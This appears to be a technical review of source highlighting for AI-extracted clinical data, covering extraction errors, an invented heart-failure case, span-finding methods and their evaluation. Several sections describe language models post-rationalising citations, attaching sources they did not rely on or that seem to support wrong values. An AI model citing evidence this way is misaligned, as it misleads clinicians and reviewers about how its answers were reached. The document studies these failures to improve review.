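# Source highlighting for AI-extracted clinical data: does it help clinicians check values and correct errors?

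## What a source highlight shows and what the reviewer has to decide

Hospitals record much of their patient information as prose, in discharge summaries, clinic letters, imaging reports and scanned forms from other hospitals. Clinical data extraction turns this prose into structured data that a computer can sort and count. Each item of that data is an *extracted value*. For example, the language models in *Converting unstructured cardiac catheterization and echocardiography reports into structured data* returned an ejection fraction of 60% from an ultrasound report containing the words "Normal left ventricular systolic function, EF 60%". Many extraction tools also mark the words, or the region of a page or image, that the value supposedly came from. The marked place is the *source span*, and marking it inside the original document is *source highlighting*, or provenance highlighting.

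A source highlight is meant to let a reviewer check an extracted value without rereading the record, and these values still need checking. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) had three doctors compare extracted items with the hospital discharge summaries they came from. Between 92.2% and 99.8% of items were correct, depending on the section of the summary. Small error rates add up when a section holds many items. For past medical history, 95.2% of items were correct, but only about 73% of cases had every item correct. Whole records are harder than single sections. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 the notes of 5,939 cancer patients, and the best models matched the registry's exact dates of diagnosis and first treatment only about 55% of the time.

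A reviewer also cannot find the errors by reading the extracted values alone. In *Who Fails Where?*, a study that extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can return perfectly formatted output with the wrong meaning. They conclude that interfaces should link each value to its source text.

### Who reviews, and what follows from an accepted error

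Filling in defined fields from free-text records has long been called *abstraction*, or chart review. People did it by hand long before language models existed. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* describes abstractors paging through electronic records screen by screen.

In the United States, a cancer registrar's job is to read pathology reports, operative notes and imaging reports, and enter the cancer type, diagnosis date and treatment into a national standard format. Fuchs and colleagues report that a registrar handles hundreds of cases a year and that each takes hours. If a registrar accepts an error, it goes into the figures on cancer incidence and outcomes, and into the lists that researchers search for trial candidates. It may stay there a long time, since the combined state data can take up to three years to reach researchers.

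Research staff abstract records to answer one question. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) wanted pain scores before and after radiation treatment for arthritis. They told the AI system to attach a supporting snippet of the note to every score or return "Not documented". Random errors mostly make an average less precise, but errors in a consistent direction are worse. For example, if a system kept copying the pre-treatment score into the follow-up field, the treatment would appear to have no effect.

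Treating clinicians usually have less time than other reviewers, and an error they accept can reach the patient the same day. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes AI summaries that attributed earlier test results to the current visit, and warns that this could falsely reassure the doctor. However, treating clinicians may know the patient, which gives them an advantage over other reviewers. Because of these differences, a finding about one group of reviewers may not hold for another.

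### One patient, two echocardiograms

Take an invented patient, a man of 67 with heart failure. His *ejection fraction* is the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves it with each beat, and doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Three documents in his record matter:

- An echocardiogram report from March 2024 gives an ejection fraction of 35%.
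- An echocardiogram report from September 2026, after two years of treatment, gives 50%.
- A clinic letter from October 2026 has an opening paragraph that its author copied from an old letter. It reads "echocardiogram: ejection fraction 35%", with no date. Further down, the letter mentions a 50% narrowing of the circumflex artery, one of the arteries that supply the heart.

The field to fill is the current ejection fraction, meaning the most recent measurement. The correct value is 50%, but the newest document in the record contains the old value.

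This scenario is plausible because drug treatment often raises the ejection fraction within a year, as *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* reports, and clinicians routinely copy old text into new notes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, used a separate category, temporal errors, for statements in copied text that no longer described the patient.

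The two numbers also lead to different care. The European Society of Cardiology's (2026) heart-failure guidelines class an ejection fraction below 50% as reduced and one of 50% or more as preserved. In a separate announcement, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) restated that certain patients whose ejection fraction is 35% or less despite optimised medication should be considered for an implantable defibrillator, a device that monitors the heart rhythm and delivers electrical pulses to correct it. If the reviewer accepts 35%, this man would wrongly be classed as having a reduced ejection fraction and as meeting the ejection-fraction threshold for a defibrillator. A cardiologist would probably catch the mistake before operating. According to Guideline Central's (2026) list of recommendations, the new guidelines call for a fresh measurement before doctors fit a resynchronisation device,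 another kind of heart implant. The mistake seems more likely to lead to an unnecessary referral, a repeat scan or a place on the wrong trial list than to an unnecessary implant.

The 35% was also correct in 2024, and it still matters. *Outcomes in Heart Failure With Improved Ejection Fraction Following Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Placement* quotes the American definition of heart failure with improved ejection fraction, which requires a first value below 40% and a later one above it. The invented patient meets that definition, but it takes both numbers to see this. Whether a span supports a value depends on what the field is for, and 35% would be the right entry in a field for the lowest ejection fraction on record.

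### Four situations

An extraction system could present this patient's ejection fraction in four ways.

| Situation | Value shown | Highlighted words | What the reviewer finds at the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right value, supporting span | 50% | "ejection fraction 50%", report of September 2026 | Value and text agree, and the value is right |
| Right value, wrong span | 50% | "50% narrowing of the circumflex artery", letter of October 2026 | The text concerns an artery, so the value is still unchecked |
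| Wrong value, contradicting span | 35% | "ejection fraction 50%", report of September 2026 | Value and text disagree |
| Wrong value, seemingly supporting span | 35% | "ejection fraction 35%", letter of October 2026 | Value and text agree, and the value is wrong |

A *supporting span* is text that establishes the value when read in context, rather than only mentioning the same subject. Context includes the date, the type of document and the surrounding text. By that test, only the September report supports a current value. The line in the letter does not, even though it has the right subject and wording and the letter has a recent date at the top.

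Highlighting ought to be best at exposing errors like the mismatch between 35% and a highlighted "50%". Schwethelm and colleagues describe a real error that a highlight would have exposed in this way. The model recorded a one-time dose of furosemide, a diuretic, as a daily dose, although the word "once" was in the source. They also describe an error that a reader could easily miss. A note listed "Stents x2" without a location, and the model returned coronary artery stents. Most readers would guess the same location from those words, but the note does not establish it.

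With the artery line highlighted, the value is right but the evidence for it is useless, so the reviewer must either search the record or reject a correct answer. Rejecting a correct AI output is called *under-reliance*, and accepting a wrong one is called *over-reliance*. Both terms judge the reviewer's decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this in *In Search of Verifiability*, because deferring to a far more accurate adviser is sensible even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. They propose judging the strategy instead. Their objection has less force for extraction than for predicting whether a borrower will default, because the answer is usually in the record and the reviewer could have looked it up. It still has some force, since a reviewer with several hundred values to check cannot look up every one.

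### What reading the span can settle

A reviewer who follows a highlight can see in a few seconds whether the extracted value is written in the source, so invented values and garbled numbers are easy to catch. The reviewer still has to answer three other questions.

The reviewer has to decide whether a highlighted value is current. *Dementia-R1* (2026) uses the term *temporal misattribution* for a case in which a note contained results from different dates and the extractor assigned a value to the wrong visit. A highlight on that value would have pointed to a real number in the right patient's note, even though the visit was wrong.

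The reviewer also has to decide whether the statement is about this patient and whether it actually asserts the finding. The extraction software in *Longitudinal phenotyping of heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* had to filter out negated mentions, hypothetical mentions and mentions of other people, such as relatives. A reviewer can often catch these by reading the whole sentence, provided the highlight doesn't cut it short. Text in the wrong chart, which *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* names as a risk of copying, is harder to catch because a paragraph about another patient's heart can still make sense there.

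Last, the reviewer has to decide whether anything is missing. An *omission* is relevant information in the record that the system did not extract or summarise, so it has no value on the screen and no highlight. In one example from Schwethelm and colleagues, a medication list included sliding-scale insulin but the extracted list did not. A reviewer could follow every highlight for the other drugs, find each of them correct, and never learn about the insulin. The invented patient's outdated 35% is partly an omission too, because the report that would correct it is not highlighted.

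### Three claims that run together

When people say that a value "has a source", they may mean that the span of text exists in the source document, that it supports the value, or that the model used it to arrive at the value. A simple computer search can check whether the span exists. Deciding whether it supports the value requires judging its meaning and context. Nobody can tell from reading the text whether the model used the span, because that is a claim about what caused the model's output.

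Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer with citations. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that answer and afterwards attach a document that agrees with it, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. They call this *post-rationalization*. When the attached document agrees, the output is identical to that of a model that based its answer on the document, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by inspecting the citation.

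For extraction, a definition of faithfulness that leaves out support is more useful. A *faithful span* is then one the model relied on, rather than one found afterwards that fits the answer. A model that returned 35% may well have relied on the copied line in the letter, and that span would be faithful even though it doesn't support a current value. A span can also be unfaithful when the value is correct. This happens if the model extracts the correct value from the September report, but a separate matching step highlights the first "50%" it finds, which is in the sentence about the artery.

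In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same, though they tested ordinary question answering rather than patient records. Their model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

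For a single decision, an unfaithful highlight should not worry a reviewer much. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful there if it lets a person verify the answer, which an unfaithful explanation can still do. A clinician confirming an ejection fraction needs a line that establishes the value, even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness matters more to people who maintain the system and want to know why it made an error and whether the error will recur. Methods of finding spans differ in which of the three claims they can support.

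### Cheap checking or apparent proof

There are two opposing hypotheses about what highlighting does to a reviewer, and both are reasonable.

On the hopeful view, highlighting makes checking easy enough that people do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the output unchecked. If the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check, more of them should check. They tested this account on maze puzzles, but clinical records appear to fit it. The median patient in Fuchs and colleagues' cohort had 202 clinical reports. Finding a value among that many reports is slow, but comparing an extracted value with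 one highlighted line takes seconds.

Fok and Weld compare good explanations to the certificate for a hard computational problem, which is difficult to find but easy to verify. Most explanations in the experiments they review do not make an answer easy to verify. Words highlighted in a film review, for instance, cannot prove that the review is positive. Fok and Weld make an exception for factual questions answered from a trusted source, where a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace. Extraction seems similar, but a letter with copied paragraphs is not quite a trusted source.

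One of their variations on the maze resembles the ejection-fraction problem. The reader has to decide which of three exits has the shortest path, and the AI draws a path to the exit it recommends. The reader can see that this exit is reachable but learns nothing about the other two. They conjecture that this drawing would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would. Finding the "most recent ejection fraction" requires the same kind of comparison. One highlighted line shows that a value exists, but the reviewer would need to see every measurement with its date to confirm that the value is the latest.

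The other hypothesis is that reviewers treat the highlight as proof instead of checking the value. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, and a highlight could increase it in two ways. First, the mere presence of a source may raise trust, whether or not anyone opens it. Both Vasconcelos and colleagues and Fok and Weld review earlier experiments in which explanations made people more inclined to agree with an AI system even when it was wrong. Second, and more subtly, a conscientious reviewer who does open the source may answer only the easier question of whether "35%" appears in the letter, not what this man's ejection fraction is now, and feel that the checking is done.

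Both hypotheses may be true, but for different kinds of error. Highlighting makes it easier to compare a value with the highlighted span, but not to search for a newer report. Reviewers with highlights should therefore catch more of the wrong values that their spans contradict, but may catch no more, or even fewer, of those that their spans seem to support. If so, the measured benefit of highlighting will depend heavily on which errors an experiment includes, and an average over all errors could support either hypothesis.

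## Producing the highlight and testing that it is the right one

Before the reviewer sees a highlight, software has to map the extracted value to a location, either a start and end position in a document or a rectangle on a scanned page. Some methods only find text that fits the value, while others give some evidence that the model relied on the text. None can guarantee that the text supports the value, so developers have to test for that separately.

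### Copying out a quotation

In the simplest method, the model copies the evidence for each value. For the invented patient with two echocardiograms, the model would return the value 50%, the name of the September report and the words "ejection fraction 50%". Ordinary software then searches the report for those words and stores where they begin and end, say at characters 412 and 433. When the reviewer clicks the value, the display scrolls to that place. Google's open-source library LangExtract links values to text this way.

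The model writes only a few extra words for each value, and searching the document for them takes almost no computing. The search also helps catch quotations that the model made up, because they usually won't appear in the document. If the search finds no match, the software can withhold the highlight and flag the value.

Models tend to correct spelling, expand abbreviations and drop line breaks when they copy text, so a strict search misses quotations that are nearly right. Developers can fall back on approximate matching, which accepts text that differs by a few characters, but this is risky with clinical numbers because "35%" and "55%" differ by one character, as do "1.0 mg" and "10 mg". A safer rule would let the wording vary a little but require numbers, units and negations to match exactly.

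Copied notes cause a different problem. If the same paragraph appears in six clinic letters, the quotation "ejection fraction 35%" matches six places, and the software has to choose one. It may well choose a letter that the model did not use, with a different date. A longer quotation or the document's name narrows the choice.

The text a model quotes may not be the text it took the value from. Language models write their output in order, so a quotation can influence the value only if it comes first. Putting the quotation first is therefore sensible, but it is weak evidence that the value came from the quoted text, because the model processes the whole record before it writes anything and may already have picked a value from another line.

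### Citations written along with the answer

Software can also number the sentences in a note so that the model can cite the relevant numbers next to each statement it writes. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, used this method as the baseline for a competition in which teams answered patients' questions from hospital notes and cited the sentences they used. The baseline model, Llama 3.3 70B, received the question and the numbered note. Whenever it broke the format or cited a sentence that did not exist, the organisers' software sent it a description of the error and prompted it again, up to five times.

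Sentence numbers take less output than quotations, and the model cannot misspell them. However, a wrong number still points to a real sentence, so searching the source text cannot catch the error as it would catch an invented quotation.

In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models mark the evidence before answering. Following eight worked examples in the prompt, the model first rewrites the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes an answer with the same tags around the statements that rest on those facts. On five sets of reasoning and reading questions, the average hallucination score of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 21.2 to 14.9 with tagging. This score measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree with each other, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that more uniform answers score better whether or not they are correct. The method also requires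 the model to write out its whole input again, which would take much more computation for a cancer patient with 202 reports than for a maths puzzle.

Wallat and colleagues sort citation methods by how likely they are to be unfaithful. If a system writes its answer first and looks for evidence in a separate step, they class the citations as unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer. Citations that the model writes along with its answer may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. In their experiment, up to 57% of such citations were post-rationalised.

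Khan and Bhuyan got lower figures when they repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words of the answer in another passage, as in the Heath Ledger example. The citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on questions about other web pages. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same base with rewards for correct answers. Two cited about as unfaithfully as the base model, and one was slightly worse.

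Neither experiment used patient records. Clinical notes might produce more of these errors, because clinicians who copy and paste repeat the same words in many places.

### A second call that looks for the evidence

A system can get citations after extraction by sending the finished values and the numbered note to a model in a separate call. For each value, the model returns the sentences that support it, or an empty list if there are none. These links cannot be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, but they can still point to good supporting spans. The method works with any extraction system, including one that gives no sources.

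This takes at least one more reading of the note, and some developers use several. In the 2026 round of the same competition, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, sent each case to GPT-5.2 five times and kept a link if at least three of the runs returned it. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had three models vote and came first. But the vote scored only 81.5, compared with 81.2 for a single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they concluded that the gain was too small to justify the extra model calls in live health systems.

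Arvan and colleagues listed four typical mistakes in their instructions to the model:

- It cites background sentences instead of the sentence that states the fact.
- It leaves out a link because another claim already uses the same sentence.
- It cites evidence for a conclusion that no single sentence in the note states.
- It cites a section heading or a checklist of symptoms.

Jonker and colleagues' system had trouble when a claim needed two sentences to support it. In one case it cited the first and missed the second, which described warning symptoms in different words. An ejection fraction and its date often appear in different sentences, so the same mistake would highlight the number for a reviewer but not the date.

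A more basic weakness is that the second call looks for support even when the value is wrong. If the extraction model returned 35% for the invented patient's current ejection fraction, the copied line in the October letter would pass any test of wording. A capable model might flag the conflict with the newer report, but if its instructions only ask for the sentence that states the value, it would be following them correctly by returning the line from the letter.

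### Matching by similarity

Embedding models offer a cheaper way to match values with text afterwards. An embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software writes the extracted value as a short phrase with vector *a* and compares it with the vector *b* of every sentence in the record. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

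cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software highlights the sentence with the highest cosine, or every sentence above a cutoff.

A crude embedding, worked out by hand, can show how this can go wrong. Each distinct word has its own place in the vector, with a 1 if the sentence contains that word and a 0 if it does not. In this example, the extraction model has correctly returned the three words "ejection fraction 50%", and the full sentence in the September report is "Left ventricle smaller than in 2024, systolic function improved, ejection fraction 50%."

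| Candidate sentence | Words | Words shared with the value | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| September report: "Left ventricle smaller than in 2024, systolic function improved, ejection fraction 50%" | 12 | 3 | 3 / (√3 × √12) = 0.50 |
| October letter: "echocardiogram: ejection fraction 35%" | 4 | 2 | 2 / (√3 × √4) = 0.58 |
| October letter: "50% narrowing of the circumflex artery" | 6 | 1 | 1 / (√3 × √6) = 0.24 |

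The copied line scores highest, so the reviewer sees a correct value of 50% next to a highlighted 35%, and may well change the value to 35%. The September sentence contains every word of the value but scores lower because its other words, which would have shown the reviewer that the measurement was new, make its vector longer.

Negation causes the same problem. With this crude embedding, the finding "pulmonary embolism" scores 0.82 against "no pulmonary embolism" but only 0.25 against "acute embolism in the right lower lobe artery".

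Real embedding models are far better than word counting and might rank all of these sentences correctly. But they still reduce each sentence to one vector and compare two vectors with a single score for how related the texts are. A sentence with the wrong year or percentage can still get a high score.

Choosing spans by similarity takes little computation, because the system can compute the vectors for a record once and then compare them quickly. However, the extraction model has no part in choosing the spans, so they are not designed to be faithful to how it produced the value.

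*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested how often GPT-4o gives the same answer when it sees only the part of a document most similar to the question. The documents were scientific papers, Wikipedia pages, contracts and medical research abstracts. With the most similar 5% of the text, the answer stayed the same for 24% to 46% of questions, depending on the collection. With 10%, it stayed the same for 49% to 78%. When GPT-4o was instead asked to name the sentences behind its answer, those sentences were enough to reproduce it for 65% to 79% of questions.

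### Removing text and asking again

Lin and colleagues then built BLIP, a method based on that check. L(T, Q) denotes model L's answer to question Q when given text T. A passage P from T counts as *verifiable provenance* if L(P, Q) means the same as L(T, Q). The passage is *minimal* if deleting any one of its sentences changes the answer.

The obvious way to find such a passage is to delete one sentence at a time and keep each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. On papers of about 9,000 tokens (word fragments), this took more than two hours and cost over a hundred times as much as the original question. BLIP shortens the search in two phases:

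1. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the original answer comes back. If that hasn't happened after about eight blocks, it switches to a binary search over the ranked list.
2. It then trims the surviving blocks. It tries deleting one sentence, then two more, then four, and goes back to one whenever a deletion changes the answer. It stops when it cannot delete any sentence.

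BLIP's final passages were 3% to 11% of the length of the documents. Finding a passage cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds. The relative cost would probably be much higher for clinical extraction, because BLIP runs a separate search for each question, while an extraction system may fill dozens of fields in one call.

Lin and colleagues report that BLIP's passages reproduce the answer 100% of the time, but the method guarantees this by accepting only passages that do. Their tests on data tables are better evidence because the researchers knew which rows contained the answer. BLIP's passage always included those rows, and it matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of questions, compared with 62% to 79% for GPT-4o's own citations.

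BLIP comes closer to a faithful span than similarity does because it is based on how the model behaves. It shows that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model used this passage when it had the whole document. If a record states a fact in two places, either one may be enough.

A passage can also be sufficient without supporting the answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper came out. BLIP can return a reference-list entry for another paper from the same year. The model gives the right year after reading that entry, but the entry is not evidence of when the first paper came out. They also warn that minimal passages become less useful when a question involves a calculation over many items. For example, if a model averages the numbers from 1 to 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal passage because it gives the same average.

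"Most recent ejection fraction" is a question of that sort, because it requires comparing dates. Suppose the model reads the whole record and correctly answers 50%. It would probably give the same answer from the sentence with the 50% alone, so BLIP would delete the date of the report and every older measurement. The reviewer needs those to check that 50% is the most recent value, even though the model can answer without them when it has only one number to choose from. If the model had wrongly answered 35%, BLIP could return the copied line from the letter, which is minimal and reproduces that answer perfectly.

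BLIP can also search for several separate passages. Finding up to five cost about 1.8 times as much as asking the original question. This could show a reviewer that a statement appears in several notes, but not that the notes conflict, since every passage has to lead to the same answer.

Lin and colleagues also asked eight people whether BLIP's passages were useful. The participants checked a model's answers to questions about four documents: police reports, legal documents, a scientific paper and financial documents. Each participant saw some answers with BLIP's passage, some with text chosen by similarity, and some with no evidence. They rated usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and BLIP's passages averaged 4.75, compared with 3.1 for the similarity passages. They said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the similarity passages.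 Without evidence, people used keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches to find the relevant text.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for clinical use. Only eight people took part, none of the documents was a patient record, and the ratings record opinions, not whether anyone caught more wrong answers. The study also compared BLIP with similarity but not with the model's own citations, which had done better in the automated tests. Lin and colleagues report elsewhere a "human review effort" of 3% to 12% of a document, but they calculated it from passage length rather than measuring it in people, and assumed that a reader given an insufficient passage would have to read the whole document.

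### Scanned and faxed pages

Records from other hospitals often arrive as faxes or scans, which are images with no searchable text. Text recognition software reads the image and returns each word with the rectangle around it, given as a page number, the position of one corner, a width and a height. The system joins the words into text for the language model and records which characters came from which rectangle. When any of the methods above finds a span in this text, the system looks up the span's rectangles, merges those on the same line, and draws the result on the page image.

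Suppose the September report came by fax, and the word "ejection" begins 300 pixels from the left and 1,200 from the top of a page that is 2,480 pixels wide. If the screen shows the page at 620 pixels wide, the software divides both coordinates by four and starts the highlight 75 pixels from the left and 300 from the top. If the software straightened a crooked page before reading it, it also has to reverse that rotation, or the highlight will land on the wrong line.

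Text recognition runs once per page, and producing the coordinates requires almost no extra processing. The coordinates only give the span's location, so its faithfulness depends entirely on the method that found it.

The most dangerous failure is a misread digit. Suppose the recognition software reads a blurred 50% as 30%. The model extracts 30%, its quotation matches the recognised text exactly, and every automatic check on that text passes. The highlight should therefore be on the picture of the page, which still shows 50%, because a reviewer who sees only the recognised text will find the same incorrect 30% there.

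Tables and forms are also difficult because recognition software may read straight across two columns and attach a number to the wrong label beside it. A tight box around "50%" hides this mistake, but a box that includes the row label and column heading lets the reviewer notice it. Some newer models read page images directly and return the highlight's coordinates themselves. This removes a step, but the coordinates can then be wrong like any other model output.

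### Checking that a span exists and supports the value

The easiest test to run is an exact-match check, which measures how many highlighted quotations appear word for word in the source document. The test could also check whether the extracted number appears in the quotation, which would automatically flag a value of 35% with a highlighted "50%". This would not help with a value such as "preserved", which a model may have correctly inferred from a number.

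Running these checks before review removes many of the errors that a highlight is best at exposing. Most of the wrong values left will have spans that seem to support them, so reviewers would see fewer errors, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

In a fair test of support, a clinician sees the span inside the full document, with its date, and judges whether it establishes the value for that field. The clinician should not know which method found the span. Two clinicians should rate at least some of the same spans, because experts disagree about evidence more than one might expect.

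Such disagreements had a large effect on scores in the ArchEHR-QA competition. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) describes how subject experts, including clinicians, labelled each sentence in the competition's notes as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the patient's question. In 2025 the organisers scored the teams with preliminary labels, then again after the annotators had resolved their differences. One team's score for citing essential sentences fell from 60.5 to 50.1, while the organisers' own baseline rose from 33.6 to 43.7. A gap of two or three points in this competition is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

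Because expert ratings are slow, some researchers have a model do the rating instead. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which splits an answer to a medical question into single statements and has a model judge whether the cited web page supports each one. Wu and colleagues tested seven language models on 800 questions and found that between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. Doctors' independent ratings backed up these results.

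Those figures probably overstate the problem for extraction, because models without web search had to cite pages from memory, whereas an extraction system already has the document. But an extraction system can fail in the same basic way, by citing a real source that does not establish the claim.

### Precision and recall on clinical notes

If experts have labelled the right sentences in advance, researchers can score a system automatically. *Precision* is the share of cited sentences that are right, and *recall* is the share of right sentences that the system cited. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a system cannot score well by citing everything or almost nothing.

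Soni and colleagues give an example in which a patient asks whether medicine could have cleared the sludge from the bile duct without ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with an endoscope. In the eight-sentence note excerpt, sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant. A sample system answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8.

Strict scoring counts only essential sentences. Two of the four citations are right, and they cover two of the four essential sentences, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. Lenient scoring also counts supplementary sentences, which raises precision to 75% (three of four), while recall stays at 50% (three of six) and F1 rises to 60%.

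In 2025, the best strict F1 was 58.8, with precision of 49.6 and recall of 72.0. About half of the sentences the winning system cited were not essential, and it missed more than a quarter of the essential ones.

CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026* split the task into four parts, two of which concern evidence. In one of those two, systems had to find the sentences needed to answer a question. According to Jonker and colleagues, the best score was a modest 63.7 and the median was 59.8. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) report in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that marking every sentence as relevant scored 44.1 on the 20 practice cases.

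In the other part, systems received an answer that a clinician had written and had to link each of its sentences to the note. This is closer to source highlighting, because the statement already exists and only its source is missing. The scores were much higher:

| Method on the 2026 linking test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models voting (Jonker and colleagues) | – | – | 81.5 |
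| One call to Gemini 2.5 Flash (Jonker and colleagues) | – | – | 81.2 |
| Five calls to GPT-5.2, three must agree (Arvan and colleagues) | 83.6 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B on a local computer (Yurt and colleagues) | 79.7 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Similarity, Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Yurt and colleagues) | 52.4 | 68.7 | 59.5 |

The two rows from Yurt and colleagues directly compare a model call with similarity. Both methods found about 70% of the correct links, but nearly half of the links that similarity proposed were wrong, compared with a fifth for the model call. Similarity was good at finding the right part of the text, but it often included sentences that were merely related.

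The gap might be smaller with a better cutoff. Yurt and colleagues chose their cutoff using the practice cases, where both of their methods scored below 26. Arvan and colleagues scored 86.0 on the same cases, so the low scores may have come from a problem in Yurt and colleagues' set-up rather than, as they suspected, from a difference between the practice and test cases.

Even the top-scoring systems produce many wrong or missing highlights. At Arvan and colleagues' score, about one in six of the links the system makes is wrong, and it misses nearly one in four of the links it should make. These entries used models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do better.

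However, real extraction is harder than this test. The competition used excerpts averaging 26 to 34 sentences, not whole records. The statements to be linked were about 15 words long, which gives a system more to match than a value such as "50%" alone. Clinicians had also written these statements from the note, so the test did not measure where a highlight lands when the value is wrong.

### Deletion tests

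None of these scores measures faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the span. To test that, researchers have to change the input and compare the outputs. The simplest way is to delete the span from the record and run the extraction again. If the value changes, the span probably influenced it.

Some values will change for other reasons. Lin and colleagues asked models the same questions 50 times with randomness turned off, and 1% to 7% of the answers still differed in wording, though nearly all of them meant the same. Deleting text can also disturb a model simply because the document now reads differently. A sound test therefore needs a control, such as deleting a stretch of similar length elsewhere in the same note. The effect of the span is then

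P(value changes | span deleted) − P(value changes | other text deleted)

Khan and Bhuyan show how misleading a test without a control can be. In one version of their experiment, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they had selected passages this way, the citation rate without any planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control to compare it with.

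Deleting text from the source could help explain why the model returned the wrong value of 35% for the invented patient. If the model returns 50% after someone deletes the copied line from the October letter, that line caused the error. A developer could then tell the model to prefer dated reports to undated statements in letters.

If the model still returns 35%, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the highlighted line in the first place, or it may have used it and then, once the line was deleted, taken the same number from the March 2024 report. To tell which, the tester would have to find and delete every copy of the statement in a record full of pasted text.

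Some systems ask the model to predict the effect of deleting text instead of actually deleting it. Arvan and colleagues told their model to call a sentence essential only if the answer would lack support without it. This is a reasonable instruction for choosing a short set of sentences, but it produces only the model's judgment of its evidence. Testing by deletion requires at least one new run for each span and another for its control. That is feasible for a sample of a few hundred values during development, but probably takes too much computation for every value in daily use.

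## Choosing what to display and which fields to send for review

Once software has found a span for each value, the designer of the review screen chooses how much text to mark, whether to show it on the original page, whether to show it before the reviewer asks for it, and whether one span is enough. The designer also decides which values a person must check. That decision may matter most, because highlighting can't help reviewers correct values they never open.

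### Document, sentence or phrase

A source reference can point to a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence, or a few words. Most research systems point to documents or paragraphs. Among the papers on evidence-based text generation in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 43% linked statements to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs, 12% to sentences, and 2% to individual tokens.

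A reviewer given only a link to a six-page discharge summary still has to do most of the searching. A highlight on "50%" alone is too short, because the number could refer to an ejection fraction or a narrowed artery. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues for marking phrases, because even a full sentence can contain a lot of irrelevant text and still lack something the reader needs. In one example, the cited text did not make clear which reef it was about.

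Models also seem to cite less well when they have to cite single sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided long documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four models answer questions, citing the chunks by number. They compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text, and another model scored the citations. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best chunk size was four or eight sentences. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B cited four to seven sentences for a statement, its F1 score was 0.51 with single-sentence chunks and 0.69 with four-sentence chunks. Chunk size made little difference to whether the answers were correct.

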